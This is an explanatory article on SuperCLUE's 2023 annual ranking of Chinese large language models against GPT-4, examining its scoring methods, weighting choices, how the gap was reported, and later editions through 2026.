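# SuperCLUE's 2023 annual report on Chinese language models and their gap with GPT-4

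## The report and how it scored the models

*中文大模型基准测评2023年度报告*, roughly "Benchmark Evaluation of Chinese Large Models: 2023 Annual Report", is a ranking of large language models that the SuperCLUE team in China published at the end of 2023. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes answers to questions and instructions after being trained on very large amounts of text. The team compared Chinese models with GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI, and with other foreign models on tasks in Chinese. SuperCLUE is also the name of the team's benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. It ranks models by their total score out of 100.

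The question behind the annual report dates from SuperCLUE's launch in May 2023, when CLUE (2023), the project SuperCLUE grew out of, wrote that it wanted to find out how well Chinese models handled different tasks and how they compared with representative foreign models and with people. The comparison with foreign models was hard to settle from company statements. The South China Morning Post (2023) reported that Chinese firms unveiled more than 100 LLMs in 2023. Presenting Ernie Bot 4 that year, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called its general abilities "by no means inferior compared to GPT-4". GPT-4 was the obvious yardstick because, after its release in March 2023, it led the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group, for roughly a year.

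### The team and its rankings

CLUE, short for Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation, began as a benchmark that Xu, Hu and colleagues presented in *CLUE* in 2020. English benchmarks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE had already given researchers a common way to compare language models across many tasks. These tests looked narrow once chatbots could answer freely on any subject, so the project created SuperCLUE.

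SuperCLUE is connected to Westlake University, in Hangzhou, through its researchers. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), published that July, describes the benchmark's design. Seven of its ten authors gave CLUE as their affiliation and three gave Westlake. Liang Xu of CLUE is the first author of both the 2020 and the 2023 paper, and Zhenzhong Lan of Westlake is the last author of both. In ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, described the team as university researchers, many of them from Westlake, though more of the 2023 paper's authors listed CLUE.

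SuperCLUE launched on 9 May 2023 with an overall list and separate lists for basic abilities and for abilities specific to Chinese. Two days later the team added Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and ChatGLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, bringing the total to ten models. The team promised monthly updates and invited developers to apply for testing. It had already received more than 20 applications.

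A test in Chinese needs more than translated English questions, as an example from the first edition shows. A man who is praised for the way he handles things replies "哪里哪里", literally "where, where", and the model must choose what he means. The right answer is that he is being modest, and one of the wrong options is that he wants the other man to name specific merits. Another group of questions dealt with idioms, classical prose, couplets, dialects and the shapes of characters, and a third covered more than 50 school, university and professional subjects, from astronomy to accounting.

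The top-ranked Chinese model changed quickly in those months. SparkDesk, from the speech-technology company iFlytek, ranked first in the May update, and the start-up MiniMax ranked first in the July paper. Another CLUE test that year, mentioned in the South China Morning Post, placed a model from the security firm Qihoo 360 ahead of SparkDesk. The rankings have continued since, and TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reported the November 2026 edition.

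### The models and their makers

Four Chinese model families matter most here. ERNIE Bot (文心一言, Wenxin Yiyan) comes from the search company Baidu. The GLM models, which include ChatGLM, come from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu AI. Baichuan comes from a start-up of the same name, and Qwen, in full Tongyi Qianwen, comes from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba.

A company's best model and its small free one may appear in a ranking under nearly the same name, so a family name alone does not identify which model was tested. HKU Business School's *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, a separate evaluation from January 2024, lists the exact versions it used: ERNIE-Bot 4.0, qwen-max, ChatGLM3-6B and baichuan2-13b-chat. The "6B" and "13B" mean 6 billion and 13 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. "ChatGLM" alone could mean a model with 6 billion parameters or one with 130 billion,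 and Xu and colleagues tested one of each size.

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 as a newer, cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer texts. SuperCLUE scores the two separately. HKU Business School's *General LLMs* also lists them separately, as gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-1106-preview, where the digits give the month and day of the version. The distinction matters when comparing Chinese models with "GPT-4", because a Chinese model may trail one of the two and lead the other.

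A model's score can also depend on whether the tester uses its API or its web version. An API lets one program send questions to another, and it gives fairly direct access to a named version of the model. The web version is the product that ordinary users see. The company may add hidden instructions, filters or a search function to it, and can change it without notice. *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* reports that in a 2024 SuperCLUE test, GPT-4 Turbo through the API scored almost four points more than GPT-4 on OpenAI's website. Because both the model and the means of access differed, the gap cannot be attributed to either alone. HKU Business School avoided this problem by testing only models with an API, which meant leaving out Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

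### From an answer to a mark

The first edition, in May 2023, consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions. Each model received the same instruction and had to choose one of four letters. If it wrote text instead, a program tried to extract the chosen letter. The answer counted as wrong if the program found none, so a model could lose marks for ignoring the format even when its answer was correct. Because this was the team's first automatic run, several people also checked all the answers, and by CLUE's account their results were basically the same as the program's. For the comparison with humans, three people answered the questions on basic and Chinese-specific abilities. The team took the majority answer, which was right 98 per cent of the time on basic abilities and 95 per cent on Chinese-specific ones.

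The team acknowledged that this edition had few questions in those two groups, and that four-option multiple-choice questions show little about how a model handles an open or subjective request. The July 2023 paper was largely an attempt to address the second problem. In it, Xu and colleagues describe three datasets called CArena, OPEN and CLOSE.

CArena holds the votes of real users. On a website called the LangYa Leaderboard, a visitor typed a question, received replies from two anonymous models and rated them. The team gathered about 9,900 votes from 15 May onwards. It then sorted the questions into ten abilities:

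- semantic understanding
- small talk
- conversation in context
- writing
- general knowledge
- code
- logic
- calculation
- role-play
- safety

Staff labelled 300 questions by hand, trained a small classifier on them to label the rest, and had four people correct its output. The paper treated votes on the platform as the gold standard that the cheaper tests should predict. The votes did not cover ERNIE Bot, SparkDesk or 360's model because the team lacked sufficient access to add them.

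OPEN consists of 600 open-ended questions, which models answer in free text. Each ability has 60, half of them single questions and half two-turn dialogues in which a person wrote a follow-up to the first question. CLOSE, which the team later called OPT, turns the single questions into multiple choice. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each one with four options and one right answer, and human reviewers then corrected the result in three stages, with three people at each. A model's CLOSE score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

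Free text has no answer key, so Xu and colleagues used a judge model, an LLM that grades the answers of other LLMs. The procedure went like this:

1. The model under test and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, both answered the same question, without any worked examples to imitate.
2. GPT-4 read the question and the two answers, and either named the better one or declared a tie.
3. In a two-turn dialogue GPT-4 judged the first turn by itself. It then judged the second with the first in view, mainly on what the second contained.
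4. The model's score was the percentage of its comparisons that ended in a win or a tie.

A score of 60 means that GPT-4 judged the model at least as good as ChatGPT in 60 of 100 comparisons, so a model that tied with ChatGPT every time would score 100. The paper prints one judgment in full, on a riddle that asks how you can throw a ball as hard as you can and have it come back without touching anything or being returned by anyone. GPT-4 preferred an answer with advice about spin and the choice of ball, though the usual solution is to throw the ball straight up.

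CLOSE and the single questions in OPEN use the same wording, so Xu and colleagues could compare the two formats directly. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored roughly 55 to 60 per cent on the closed questions, while their open-ended results varied far more. Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores, but this is weak evidence because the correlation was about 0.5, which cannot reach significance with only eight models. The difference in spread is the better reason to doubt that multiple choice separates models well.

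The method had changed by April 2024. According to ChinAI, the team put 2,194 questions to 32 models for that edition and had four judge models, including GPT-4 Turbo, score the answers from 1 to 5. The ten abilities tested now included tool use and long texts, while small talk and conversation in context were no longer separate categories. The test set was more than twice the size of OPEN and CLOSE combined. Using four judges also made the results less dependent on any single model, though such judges may still be unreliable.

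The change of scale is easy to overlook and probably matters as much as any of this. Suppose, using invented marks, that a model's answers always deserve a 4 and ChatGPT's always deserve a 3. The model wins every comparison and scores 100 under the July 2023 rule, while under the April 2024 rule it averages 4 out of 5. If it improves until every answer deserves a 5, its score under the first rule stays at 100 and its score under the second rises to 5. Comparisons with a fixed opponent stop measuring progress once a model reliably beats that opponent, which GPT-4 was already close to doing in July 2023. Scores from the two designs therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

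The annual report falls between these two editions, and neither edition's figures apply to it. The July 2023 edition used 600 open-ended questions and a contest with ChatGPT, while the April 2024 edition used 2,194 questions and marks from 1 to 5. SourcePulse's *SuperCLUE by CLUEbenchmark*, a summary of the team's public repository, describes a third arrangement, with a larger test set, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and twelve abilities in four groups: language, professional knowledge, safety and "AI agent" (using tools and planning tasks). This arrangement must be later than the July paper, since GPT-4 Turbo did not exist then. But the summary does not name the edition it describes, so it is a weak guide to what the team did at the end of 2023.

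### From marks to a total score

A single ranking requires a single number, and somebody has to decide how much each part of the test contributes. With two parts the formula is short:

total = *w* × open-ended score + (1 − *w*) × closed score

Here *w* is the weight of the open-ended part, a number between 0 and 1.

Xu and colleagues tested weighted combinations of the closed questions, the single open questions and the two-turn dialogues to find which best predicted real users' votes in CArena. The best combination gave a weight of 0.51 to the dialogues, 0.49 to the closed questions and zero to the single open questions. Its correlation with the votes was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the dialogues alone and 0.80 for the closed questions alone. They used this result to argue for keeping multiple-choice questions in the test despite their faults.

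The rise in correlation from 0.90 to 0.94 is weak evidence for the choice of weights. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's scores gives the published values when only the five Chinese models on the voting platform are included. With so few models, the rise could easily be luck, and a sixth model might have produced quite different weights. The paper also presented the weights as a finding about user preferences, not as a rule for the public ranking. On 30 November 2023, a user of CLUEbenchmark, the team's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, asked how to get from the paper's metrics to the leaderboard scores.

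In an invented example, Model A scores 90 on the open-ended questions and 80 on the closed ones, while Model B scores 70 and 76. Model A leads by 20 points on the open-ended questions and 4 on the closed ones, so its overall lead grows with the weight given to the open-ended questions.

| Weight of the open-ended part | Total of model A | Total of model B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82.0 | 74.8 | 7.2 |
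| 0.51 | 85.1 | 72.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.80 | 88.0 | 71.2 | 16.8 |

The gap between the two models more than doubles across the rows, although their answers are the same in each. They are 20 points apart on the open-ended part and 4 on the other, so the gap in the total is 4 + 16*w*, where *w* is the weight on the open-ended part. Each increase of 0.1 in *w* adds 1.6 points to the gap.

The invented marks, if anything, understate the differences in the real results. In July 2023, GPT-4 was 10 points ahead of MiniMax on the closed, multiple-choice questions and almost 37 points ahead on the open-ended questions combined. Giving multiple choice more weight would therefore have made the gap between American and Chinese models smaller. There is no sign that the team chose its weights to influence the gap, but a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from the models and how much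 from the formula.

Weights can also decide which model comes first. 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026) lists those for the July 2026 edition: 25 per cent for programming as an agent, 18 for mathematics, 16 each for science, following instructions precisely and avoiding invented facts, and 9 for planning tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max led Kimi-K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, by 71.48 to 70.68, although Kimi-K3 scored more than 7 points higher in programming. If the total is a plain weighted average, raising the weight of programming to a third and shrinking the others in proportion would have put Kimi-K3 ahead. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that under the rules of November 2026, models within one point of each other, as these two were, share a place.

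## How large the gap with GPT-4 was

L-Squared and Zhang's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the top Chinese model in SuperCLUE's October 2023 ranking was about 17 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on a 100-point scale, but only about 3 points behind GPT-4. The size of the gap therefore depends on which models one compares. SuperCLUE's annual report, published at the end of the year, has its own totals, so the October scores should not be read as the report's results.

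### Turbo, GPT-4 and the averages

L-Squared (an anonymous contributor) and Irene Zhang (an editor at ChinaTalk) wanted to know whether Chinese models were really years behind. They used the ranking as of 15 November, which included the newly released GPT-4 Turbo. The Chinese model in the comparison was Kimi, a chatbot from Moonshot AI.

| Model | Total score, October 2023 ranking | Kimi's position |
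|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89 | about 17 behind |
| GPT-4 | 75 | about 3 behind |
| Claude 2 | 72.46 | about level |
| Kimi | about 72 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.12 | about 1 ahead |

Kimi's score in the table is inferred. L-Squared and Zhang write that "GPT-4" was seventeen points ahead of Kimi, but they don't say which GPT-4 they mean. Subtracting seventeen from the score of the model listed as GPT-4 would put Kimi at 58, far below GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with their description of Kimi as close to GPT-4 in some respects. Subtracting it from GPT-4 Turbo's 89 gives 72, which fits that description. Because 89 and 17 are both rounded, Kimi's true score could be anywhere from about 71 to 73, and its lead over GPT-3.5 could be close to zero.

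The slip matters because L-Squared and Zhang also tried the models themselves. They set two prompts for each of five office tasks and concluded that the gap between Kimi and GPT-4 was "not that big". They cautioned that, given the seventeen-point gap in the ranking, a larger test might well show GPT-4's superiority more clearly. But they began testing on 2 November, before OpenAI released Turbo, and they compared Kimi's capacity for long texts with that of GPT-4-32k, an older version. The GPT-4 they tried was therefore probably the version that scored 75 points, at least when they started. Their impression and the ranking disagree much less than they thought, although ten prompts are too few to confirm a 3-point difference.

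A third way to measure the gap is to compare the average scores of foreign and Chinese models. The four foreign models in the table average 76.9, or 72.9 without GPT-4 Turbo. Kimi scores about 5 points below the average with GPT-4 Turbo and about 1 point below the average without it.

Unlike Kimi's score, the average for Chinese models depends on which models are included, and weaker entries lower it. Suppose a ranking has five Chinese models, with invented scores of 72, 70, 66, 60 and 52. Their average is 64, almost 13 points below the four foreign models. If the maker of the weakest model withdraws it, the average rises to 67 and the gap shrinks to about 10, although no model has improved.

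SuperCLUE's way of choosing models could easily have this effect. Chinese developers could apply for testing, while the team picked the foreign models itself, so a ranking was likely to include many low-scoring Chinese models and only a few foreign ones, most of them strong. A weak foreign model can have the opposite effect. In the May 2023 update, according to CLUE, GPT-4 scored 23 points above SparkDesk, the best Chinese model, and GPT-3.5 scored 13 above it, an average lead of 18 points. The same update included Vicuna-13B, a small foreign model that scored 20 points below SparkDesk. Including it cuts the average foreign lead to about 5 points.

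The average is close to useless for judging whether China's best had caught up with America's best. It is more informative about the typical product on the market, provided the same models are included each time.

### The trend over 2023

The May update and the October ranking give two fixed points for the year before the annual report.

| Ranking | Top Chinese model | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-4 Turbo |
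|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SparkDesk | 13 behind | 23 behind | not yet released |
| October 2023 | Kimi | about 1 ahead | about 3 behind | about 17 behind |

The gap between Chinese models and GPT-4 almost closed in five months. But OpenAI's models had also improved, so the gap with the best foreign model at the time narrowed only from 23 points to 17, which was still a large lead.

Neither fall is a clean measure of progress, because the team added open-ended questions in between. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were in both rankings, and GPT-4's lead shrank from about 10 points in May to less than 4 in October. Some of that narrowing may be real, since OpenAI updated both models during the year, but a point in October seems to have represented a larger difference in ability than a point in May, at least in that part of the scale.

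Measuring the gap as a multiple of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoids some of this. SparkDesk trailed GPT-4 by 2.3 times that distance in May, and Kimi trailed it by about 0.8 times in October. By this rough measure, the leading Chinese model still gained a good deal on GPT-4, though less than the drop from 23 points to 3 suggests.

The order of the models is stronger evidence than the size of the gaps between them. In May, no Chinese model in the ranking had reached GPT-3.5. In July, L-Squared and Zhang note, users' votes on the project's battle platform put MiniMax above it. By October, Kimi was level with GPT-3.5 or slightly ahead. Few other Chinese models can have been, because only about one point separated Kimi from GPT-3.5, and any model ranked between them had to score within that range. So when the team wrote its annual report, the best Chinese companies had only just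 passed GPT-3.5, and most others had not.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also rose during the year. In May they were near the bottom. Vicuna-13B was 43 points behind GPT-4, and BELLE-13B, a Chinese model, was more than 10 points above Vicuna. Both have 13 billion parameters and derive from LLaMA, which the American company Meta had released to researchers, so BELLE's extra training in Chinese is the most likely reason for its lead. By autumn the high-ranked Chinese models included Yi-34B, from Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI. L-Squared and Zhang left it out of their own trial, partly because ordinary users could not yet reach it directly and it did not face the safety measures required of public chatbots. They also mention that its developers at first failed to credit Meta for the Llama architecture they used. Chinese open-weight models therefore owed some of their strength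 in 2023 to American ones, and according to ChinAI, Meta still led in open-weight models in April 2024.

### Where the gap was wide and where it was narrow

Reasoning and calculation were the weak areas, with most models other than GPT-4 scoring between 30 and 50 in each in May. GPT-4 was at least 20 points ahead of the rest in logical reasoning, and CLUE reports a lead of the same size in writing. Calculation was hard for GPT-4 as well, and it scored 30 points below people.

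Chinese models did best on general tasks such as conversation and role-play. CLUE put their results at 60 to 70 per cent on basic abilities, and at 30 to 60 per cent on professional subjects and on tasks specific to Chinese. They did better on the Chinese tasks than Vicuna, which had little Chinese training, but CLUE still advised Chinese developers to train their models more on such tasks.

Knowledge questions separated the best models least. Later in 2023, AndesGPT, a model from the phone maker OPPO, scored 98.33 in SuperCLUE's knowledge category, according to Gizchina's *OPPO announces new progress in AndesGPT large model*. The maximum was 100, so no rival could lead it by more than 1.67 points. Answering 59 of 60 questions successfully would also give 98.33, and the design that Xu and colleagues described in July had 60 open-ended questions for each ability. If OPPO's score came from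 a set of that size, each question was worth 1.67 points, and one or two answers could have changed the order of the top few models in the category.

The same pattern appeared in a separate test by the Shanghai AI Lab, where Chinese models trailed GPT-4 Turbo in complex reasoning but were competitive in knowledge and in Chinese (Liu, 2024, *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*).

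ERNIE Bot beat GPT-4 in one category of SuperCLUE's November ranking. L-Squared and Zhang do not name the category, and they cite this result as a reason to distrust the ranking, because ERNIE Bot had done badly in their own trial. It described a podcast mostly about Kenya as comparing the economies of North and South Tasmania. Its input limit was also so low that they had to split an English passage of under 500 words into three pieces for it to edit.

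Those are serious faults in a product, but a model with them could still lead on short questions in Chinese. HKU Business School's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* ranked Ernie Bot 4 first overall in Chinese, with GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead in English. So a lead in one category is believable, but it is weak evidence about the total score, especially if each category had only a few dozen questions.

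L-Squared and Zhang's trial included tasks that a ranking in Chinese leaves out, such as editing English. GPT-4 was the best at this, and the only model whose version of a law school's advertisement they would have used unchanged. They saw little difference between GPT-4 and Kimi in brainstorming, summarising, writing Chinese and finding information online. GPT-4 ended a professional email with a literal translation of an English sign-off, while the Chinese models used the customary four-character wishes. But GPT-4 beat Kimi at Tang-style poetry, so even within Chinese writing, which model did better depended on the task.

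The widest difference they found was in which requests the models refused, which had little to do with skill. Kimi and ChatGLM refused all four of their questions about Taiwan, and ERNIE Bot attempted one, copying its answer from a government white paper. GPT-4 answered all four at length. ChatGLM also declined to edit a hospital's introduction until they removed a reference to the Cultural Revolution. The measured gap between the same models would depend on whether a benchmark counted such refusals as failures, counted them as safe behaviour or avoided the subjects.

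### What a point is worth

The relative size of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's 89 and Kimi's 72 depends on how it is measured. Kimi's score was 81 per cent of Turbo's, but that doesn't mean Kimi had 81 per cent of Turbo's ability, because zero on the test does not mean zero ability. If the whole test were multiple choice with four options, a model that guessed at random would score about 25. That would be a fairer starting point, and Kimi would then have 47 points to Turbo's 64, or 73 per cent. Measured by marks lost, Kimi lost 28 and Turbo lost 11, so Kimi lost about two and a half times as many.

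Points don't represent equal steps in ability either. In the October ranking, GPT-4 scored 3.9 points above GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 14 points above GPT-4. If every point stood for the same amount of ability, Turbo's improvement over GPT-4 would be more than three times GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, which is very hard to believe of a cheaper version of the same model. More likely, the questions, the marking or the way the team accessed each model stretched the upper part of the scale. Most of the 17-point gap between Kimi and Turbo lies in that part, which is a good reason not to treat it as nearly six times the 3-point gap between Kimi and GPT-4.

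SuperCLUE scores also aren't directly comparable across editions. In a test the following spring, reported in *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.13, ten points below Turbo's October total, while GPT-4 scored 75.32, almost the same as before. Turbo's lower score probably reflects changes in the test rather than a decline in the model.

Converting the gap from points into time requires finding when a foreign model first reached a Chinese model's current level. Kimi's total in October 2023 was between those of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released with ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By this measure, Kimi was 7 to 11 months behind. The estimate is crude because OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since its release, which would make the lag shorter, and because companies may hold a finished model for months before releasing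 it. It also applies only to the Chinese tasks in the test.

In June 2023, the policy researcher Helen Toner and her co-authors wrote in Foreign Affairs that China trailed in LLMs by "years, not months". L-Squared and Zhang doubted this after trying Kimi. The October scores support their doubt, but only for Chinese office tasks and test questions.

The 17 points between Kimi and GPT-4 Turbo can't be converted into a time lag in this way. Turbo was only days old when L-Squared and Zhang recorded its score, so it was too early to measure a lag. The lag would be the time it took a Chinese company to match Turbo, which could only be forecast in November 2023. Similarly, Epoch AI could measure GPT-4's long lead on its index only after another model had ended that lead.

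## How the ranking was quoted and what later editions showed

The gap with GPT-4 was already in the news when the annual report came out. On 23 December 2023, Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) reported a claim by Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, that the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and were closing in on GPT-4. The claim about GPT-3.5 agrees with SuperCLUE's October ranking. Whether the models were closing in on GPT-4 depends on whether Dou meant GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which was much further ahead. The headline mentioned only the narrowing gap with GPT-4, although the comparison with GPT-3.5 is more informative about where Chinese models stood.

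Five weeks later Yicai, a Chinese business news service, stressed the opposite, with a headline about weak reasoning in the Shanghai AI Lab's test. But Liu also reported that GLM-4, Qwen-Max and ERNIE Bot 4.0 had scored just below GPT-4 Turbo in that test, which could equally have supported a headline about catching up.

### Company announcements

SuperCLUE ranked models separately on ten abilities, so a company whose model had a middling total could still quote a high rank in one of them. In September 2023 OPPO cited the knowledge ranking, where AndesGPT scored 98.33. Gizchina reported that this put the model second to GPT-4 and first in China, but gave neither its SuperCLUE total nor its scores for the other nine abilities. The top models' knowledge scores were so close that second place was weak support for any claim.

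Later coverage exaggerated the claim. InfoKomputer's Indonesian headline, *Wow Kemampuan Model AI Oppo Berada Satu Level di Bawah GPT-4*, placed the ability of OPPO's model "one level below GPT-4", and only the text underneath limited this to knowledge. Gizchina credited AndesGPT with a record 89.6 on SuperGLUE, an English benchmark with a name similar to SuperCLUE, although other models had passed 90 on it by 2021.

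In January 2024 AndesGPT came first among models with 7 billion parameters in a different ranking, by the evaluation platform OpenCompass. 环球网's *2023年全球智能手机市场出货量公布 OPPO位居第四*, an article mainly about phone sales, cited this result. Both results may be correct, but the earlier one covers a single ability and this one a single size of model, so neither shows how AndesGPT compared with the best Chinese models overall.

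This way of quoting SuperCLUE results continued in 2026, when the headline of ITBear科技资讯's *国产文生图模型首度登顶全球第一！ArtArk 斩获 SuperCLUE 榜首* combined ArtArk's first place in a SuperCLUE ranking of image generators with its full marks for matching pictures to their descriptions.

In spring 2024, the Chinese AI company SenseTime made a more informative announcement, because it used a total score. Its SenseChat V5 had scored 80.03 in SuperCLUE's test, against 79.13 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. According to *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, that version dated from January, and OpenAI had released another in April. SenseChat did especially well on long texts, but the same article put it clearly behind GPT-4 in programming, and also behind Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Although the headline had a Chinese model "officially" overtaking GPT-4 Turbo, the article ended by placing Chinese models a long way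 behind OpenAI's newest model.

The 0.9-point lead was also very small, equivalent to about 20 perfect answers if the roughly 2,194 questions counted equally. Under SuperCLUE's November 2026 rule on ties, SenseChat and GPT-4 Turbo would have shared a place.

### Analysts abroad

Foreign analysts drew rather different conclusions from the ranking about the competition between China and the United States. In Table.Media's *Chinese AI companies quickly become better at language processing* (2024), the China consultancy Sinolytics cited the February 2024 results, in which GPT-4 led in Chinese with ERNIE Bot close behind, but added that Chinese companies were progressing "much faster" than American ones at processing Chinese.

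A single ranking can show which model leads, but measuring how fast models improve takes at least two, and SuperCLUE kept changing its test, which makes its rankings hard to compare. Comparing gains in points also favours models that start lower, because scores stop at 100. A model that scores 50 can gain 30 points, but one that scores 89 can gain at most 11.

Two months later, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI described the gap as "significant". In the April edition, GPT-4 Turbo was more than 4 points ahead of both ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3, even though the test was in Chinese. "Significant" may differ from Sinolytics's "closely followed" mostly in wording, since neither phrase corresponds to a fixed number of points.

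ChinAI gave its readers more information for judging the figure than the headlines did. Ding translated the team's summary and explained how many questions the team had asked and how models had graded the answers. The newsletter also included a comparison of the top three Chinese models in every edition of the past year. A first tier was forming, with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the large companies and Zhipu AI, Baichuan, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the start-ups. Repeated high rankings are stronger evidence than scores, because a harder test lowers every model's score but does not necessarily change their order.

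The most sceptical of these readings is Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, from an American research institute. It examines SuperCLUE's October 2024 report, which the team released that November, and objects to the report's claim that Chinese open-source models were "leading globally". Whether that is true depends on the size of model and the task:

- Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Chinese ones averaged 7.14 points more than foreign ones. The best, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 60.61, against 55.48 for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it.
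- In the humanities, the leading Chinese models were 0.14 points behind OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest.
- On hard reasoning tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview was well ahead. One task was to help students choose courses within a budget, and Chinese models often missed crucial steps.

The Jamestown Foundation's warning is sound, but its own analysis mixes up results from different editions. It says SuperCLUE treated 60 as the mark of above-standard performance in 2024 because most models score between 55 and 60, and it cites the July 2023 paper for this. Xu and colleagues did find such a cluster in that paper, among Chinese models on multiple-choice questions, but their finding can't establish the average score on a different test more than a year later.

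### The gap from 2024 to 2026

The later editions record a gap that closed and reopened.

| Test | Leading foreign models | Chinese model compared | Result for the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | ERNIE Bot 4.0, Baichuan3 | more than 4 points behind |
| Spring 2024, SenseTime's announcement | GPT-4 Turbo, January version | SenseChat V5 | 0.9 points ahead |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | third place |
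| October 2024 | o1-preview | best Chinese model | 8.19 per cent behind |
| Early November 2026 | Gemini-4-Argon | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 12.16 points behind |

By mid-2024, five Chinese models had passed GPT-4 Turbo. Jiang's *Alibaba’s AI model outperforms Chinese rivals, ranks just behind OpenAI, Anthropic* lists their makers as Alibaba, DeepSeek, SenseTime, OPPO, and Tsinghua University with Zhipu AI. OPPO, which had advertised a single ability in September 2023, could now cite its place in the overall ranking.

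Five Chinese models ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, but none had caught up with the newest American models. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May and Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and both ranked above Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the best of the Chinese models. A journalist could truthfully report either result from the same table.

These results also show how long Chinese companies took to catch up with GPT-4 Turbo, which was still unknown in November 2023. SenseChat V5 matched Turbo's January version about six months after Turbo's first release, and several companies had passed Turbo within about eight months. That is close to Kimi's lag of 7 to 11 months behind OpenAI in October 2023. Chinese companies were staying well under a year behind, at least on Chinese test questions.

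OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, then widened the gap to 8.19 per cent. The Jamestown Foundation dates this to August 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until 12 September, so the figure must come from a later test, probably the October edition. The figure may also be a share of the leader's score rather than a number of points. If so, a leading score of 80, for example, would mean a gap of about 6.6 points.

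A new foreign model can widen the gap because the gap is the distance to whichever foreign model is best at the time. Chinese models can improve steadily for months and still be further behind on the day a foreign competitor releases something better. The reverse happens too, as SenseTime's result showed within weeks of the April edition.

The newest full edition is from November 2026 and covers 19 models. According to TechWeb, Google's Gemini-4-Argon came first with 73.62 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol second with 71.76. Kimi-K3.1-Pro was the best Chinese model with 61.46, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 with 58.95 and GLM-5.3 with 50.66. TechWeb's headline mentioned that Kimi was first in China and Gemini first overall, but not the 12-point gap between them. 快科技 listed the five groups of tasks and told readers to treat the ranking only as a reference, since results in practice vary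 with the situation and the prompt.

Within a fortnight, two more models joined Kimi in first place among Chinese models. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 61.61 points and Tencent's Hy4 61.01, close enough to Kimi's score to count as a tie. The headline omits that the tie is only among Chinese models. Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points more than its predecessor, but this mostly brought Alibaba level with Moonshot AI, and the gap between the best Chinese model and Gemini shrank by only 0.15 points, to 12.01. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same week, so the comparison soon needed another update.

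The gap between Chinese models and Gemini varied widely by task. Hy4 had the highest score of any Chinese model for handling very long texts, 88.86, about 7 points behind Gemini. Qwen4-Max trailed Gemini by almost 10 points in avoiding invented facts. The gap was about 39 points in following precise instructions, where Hy4 had the best Chinese score, 50.00, and Gemini scored 88.97. Chinese companies could narrow the overall gap more by improving on that task than through any remaining gains on long texts.

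Programming scores need some caution because the set of tasks was apparently small. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69, and their predecessors both scored 42.31, which would correspond to completing 15 and 11 tasks out of 26. The older Qwen model ran out of time on 69.23 per cent of tasks and Tencent's on 26.92 per cent, which also fits a total of 26. If there were 26 tasks, each was worth almost 4 points in the category, and each new model's entire improvement came from completing four more tasks.

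### Why scores from different editions cannot be subtracted

Alibaba's 2026 results are the clearest example of why scores from different editions shouldn't be compared directly. Qwen3.8-Max came first in the July edition with 71.48 points, and a later version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, scored about 43.2 in November. A direct comparison would imply that the model had become about 28 points worse in four months.

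Changes to the test are a far likelier explanation. According to 快科技, the July edition included scientific reasoning and planning. November's five groups of tasks included neither, but did include very long texts. The one category that kept its name, programming as an agent, also seems to have become harder, as Qwen's score fell from 68.42 to 42.31. The July edition covered only twelve models, all Chinese, so it has no gap with foreign models to compare with November's.

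A simple formula shows what goes wrong:

score = *a* + *b* × ability

Here *a* reflects how easy the test and its marking are, and *b* reflects how far apart the test spreads models of different ability. Because *a* can differ between editions, a harder test can make a model look weaker. Within one edition *a* is the same for every model, so subtracting one score from another removes it. The gap between two scores still depends on *b*, so the same difference in ability can produce 4 points in one edition and 15 in another.

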